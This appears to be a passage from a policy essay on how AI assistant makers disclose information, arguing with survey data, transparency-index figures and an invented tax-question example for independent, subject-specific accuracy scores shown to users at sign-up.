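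Zou goes too far in concluding that protective behaviour follows knowledge and not concern. In these figures, a two-point increase in concern is associated with as much additional protective behaviour as knowing the policy is. The survey also can't show that telling people the policy would make them act, because someone who opens the settings to delete their history may learn the policy there.

An experiment in the same survey gives better evidence that disclosure can affect which product people pick. Zou showed each person six pairs of invented plans, with randomly varied price and data terms side by side, and let them refuse both. Removing human review of conversations from a plan made people 11.6 points more likely to choose it. Removing sponsored answers raised that likelihood by 6.7 points, and removing training on conversations raised it by 3.1. People valued these changes at $11.20,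 $6.46 and $2.97 a month, respectively.

The choices were hypothetical, and people may read a survey question more carefully than a sign-up page. Still, when participants could compare products on the same attributes while choosing, they used that information. Accuracy wasn't one of the attributes, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would pay for better answers.

### What developers publish

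Developers disclose much more than this, but in a form that few customers could use. A system card, or model card, is a developer's document about a model, usually with test results and an account of its risks. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards. Reading the card would take about two hours.

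Reading two model cards may not show which model is better. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) explain in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* that developers often run different tests, or run the same test with different versions, tools or settings. On several well-known tests, the leading models also score so close to the maximum that small differences mean little.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle.

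Part of the fall may have occurred because the researchers changed the list and raised the standard for several items. But companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

The index doesn't show which model gives better advice, and its makers don't claim that it does. Thirty-four of its 100 items concern the resources behind a model, such as data, computing power and water. Only four concern the model's capabilities, and none covers its accuracy on tax, law or medicine, so IBM could have earned its score of 95 with a mediocre model.

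No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. Of the four capability items, this one bears directly on choice. A model that has already seen the test questions can score well on them and still fail on new ones, so a buyer can't tell how much of a high score would carry over to their own questions.

Model cards can be more useful when a product has only one job. In November 2026, OpenAI published one for an image classifier that helps online platforms find child sexual abuse material. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcome the card's evaluation details, which they say platforms previously lacked and need in order to use such a system effectively. A platform knows what it wants the classifier to do, whereas a general chatbot answers questions on thousands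 of subjects, and its average score can hide a weakness in any of them.

### Two invented assistants and a tax return

Suppose an independent tester asks two assistants the same questions, a tenth of which are about tax. The assistants and figures are invented.

| Correct answers | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 90% | 86% |
| Tax questions | 70% | 85% |
| Other questions | 92% | 86% |

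A taxpayer who sees only the first row will choose A and get 30 wrong answers in every 100 tax questions, twice as many as with B. The overall score is accurate and the tester is honest, but the score doesn't show how accurate each model is on tax questions.

A is still the better single assistant for most people. It scores about 6 points higher than B on non-tax questions and 15 points lower on tax questions, so it is right more often for anyone whose questions are less than about 29% tax. But someone with the same mix of questions as the test could use B for tax questions and A for everything else, and would be right 91.5% of the time, more often than with either alone. They could do this only if the tester published the second row.

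### What a useful disclosure needs

The taxpayer needs a score for tax questions. It doesn't have to be very detailed, but it should give separate results for kinds of questions where the models rank differently. In the tests of election answers, for example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini were close in English but far apart in Spanish, so a voter who asks in Spanish needs a separate score.

The figures also have to be comparable, so every assistant needs the same questions, the same marking and similar settings. If A's maker reports 70% on a hard tax exam and B's reports 85% on an easy one, the taxpayer can't tell from those figures which is better. The UK AI Security Institute and the EvalEval Coalition are working on the related problem of making results reproducible (Ghosh, 2026, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*). If others can repeat a test and get the same result,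 they can add another assistant to the comparison.

Someone other than the maker should measure an AI model's performance, because a maker can choose favourable test questions without stating anything false, as some legal AI companies appear to have done. Requiring companies to disclose more doesn't prevent this, and the American model cards for hospital software had the same weakness.

The score must also come from the version that will answer the taxpayer's question. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders cannot currently confirm that the system they are using is the one an inspector examined. Tang compares this with operating systems, where each component can have a hash, a short code computed from the software. If anyone alters the software, the code changes. A similar code for a model would show whether it had changed since the test, but the company's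 instructions to the model and the model's search tools can also affect the answers.

People should see the figures while they are choosing. Zou's participants saw data terms beside the price and used them. In ordinary life, most users don't know whether their assistant trains on their conversations. An accuracy figure would help more on a sign-up page or in a model menu than deep in a system card.

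For the taxpayer, all of this could fit on two lines:

| Assistant | Tax questions answered correctly | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% (margin of error 8 points) | November 2026, current version |
| B | 85% (margin of error 6 points) | November 2026, current version |

The margins of error are calculated for about 120 questions per assistant. Including them would keep people who understand margins of error from reading much into a gap of two or three points.

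Experiments support only some of these features. The argument for task-specific scores is based on arithmetic, and the one for independent measurement on makers' incentives. An experiment would test the whole idea much better if it let people choose between two real assistants, with and without such a table, and then graded the answers they got.

### Cost, gaming and new versions

By the formula used earlier, an evaluator testing one subject would need to ask each assistant about 118 questions to tell 70% accuracy from 85%. Marking both assistants' answers, at ten minutes each, would take about 39 hours. Covering twenty subjects and ten assistants would take nearly 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. That is a lot for a small charity, but very little for an industry this size, and far less time than users would need to repeat the work separately. A large gap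 in one subject also takes fewer questions to detect than the four-point gap in overall accuracy, which would take more than 1,000 to each assistant.

Companies will also try to do well on any test that affects sales. They could train a model on the questions, or test many versions privately and publish only the best score, as critics accused some of doing on Arena. A tester can make this harder by keeping the questions secret, replacing them regularly and publishing the old ones so that outsiders can check their quality. The tester can also use ordinary accounts so that the company can't supply a special version. Some gaming will remain, but the test serves its purpose when a company raises its score by improving its answers to all kinds of tax question.

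New versions are a more serious difficulty, because an annual score would usually describe a model that the company had already replaced. Free Systems lists nine OpenAI models with system cards from April 2025 to September 2026, about one every two months. But retesting is faster than a first test, where the slow parts are writing good questions and establishing the correct answers. Once those are done, a tester can put the questions to a new version in an afternoon and mark its responses within days. Until the marking is finished, the table should show the new version as untested and not carry over the old score.

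### Readers who ignore labels, or trust them too much

Many people will never look at the table. The British users who chose an assistant because it came with an app did not compare products, and a better label would not have changed that. They can still get some of the benefit if an employer, phone maker or city uses the table to decide which assistant to install. One purchasing officer who reads the tax row can keep thousands of people from being given an assistant that is worse at tax advice. Newspapers and consumer organisations can also base recommendations on the figures.

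Labels can fail even when people notice them. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment remembered the AI label, but it had no effect because they already knew what it disclosed, so making such a label larger would not help.

A good accuracy score could also make people too trusting. Jones and colleagues found that most students gave up a correct answer when they knew that the adviser arguing against it had been right four times out of four. Someone who picks B for its 85% accuracy will still get 15 wrong answers in every 100 tax questions, and can't tell from the score which ones. Highlighting like that in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment could help users spot some of them, provided the model's confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The tester could also check this by measuring how often answers marked as doubtful turn out to be wrong.
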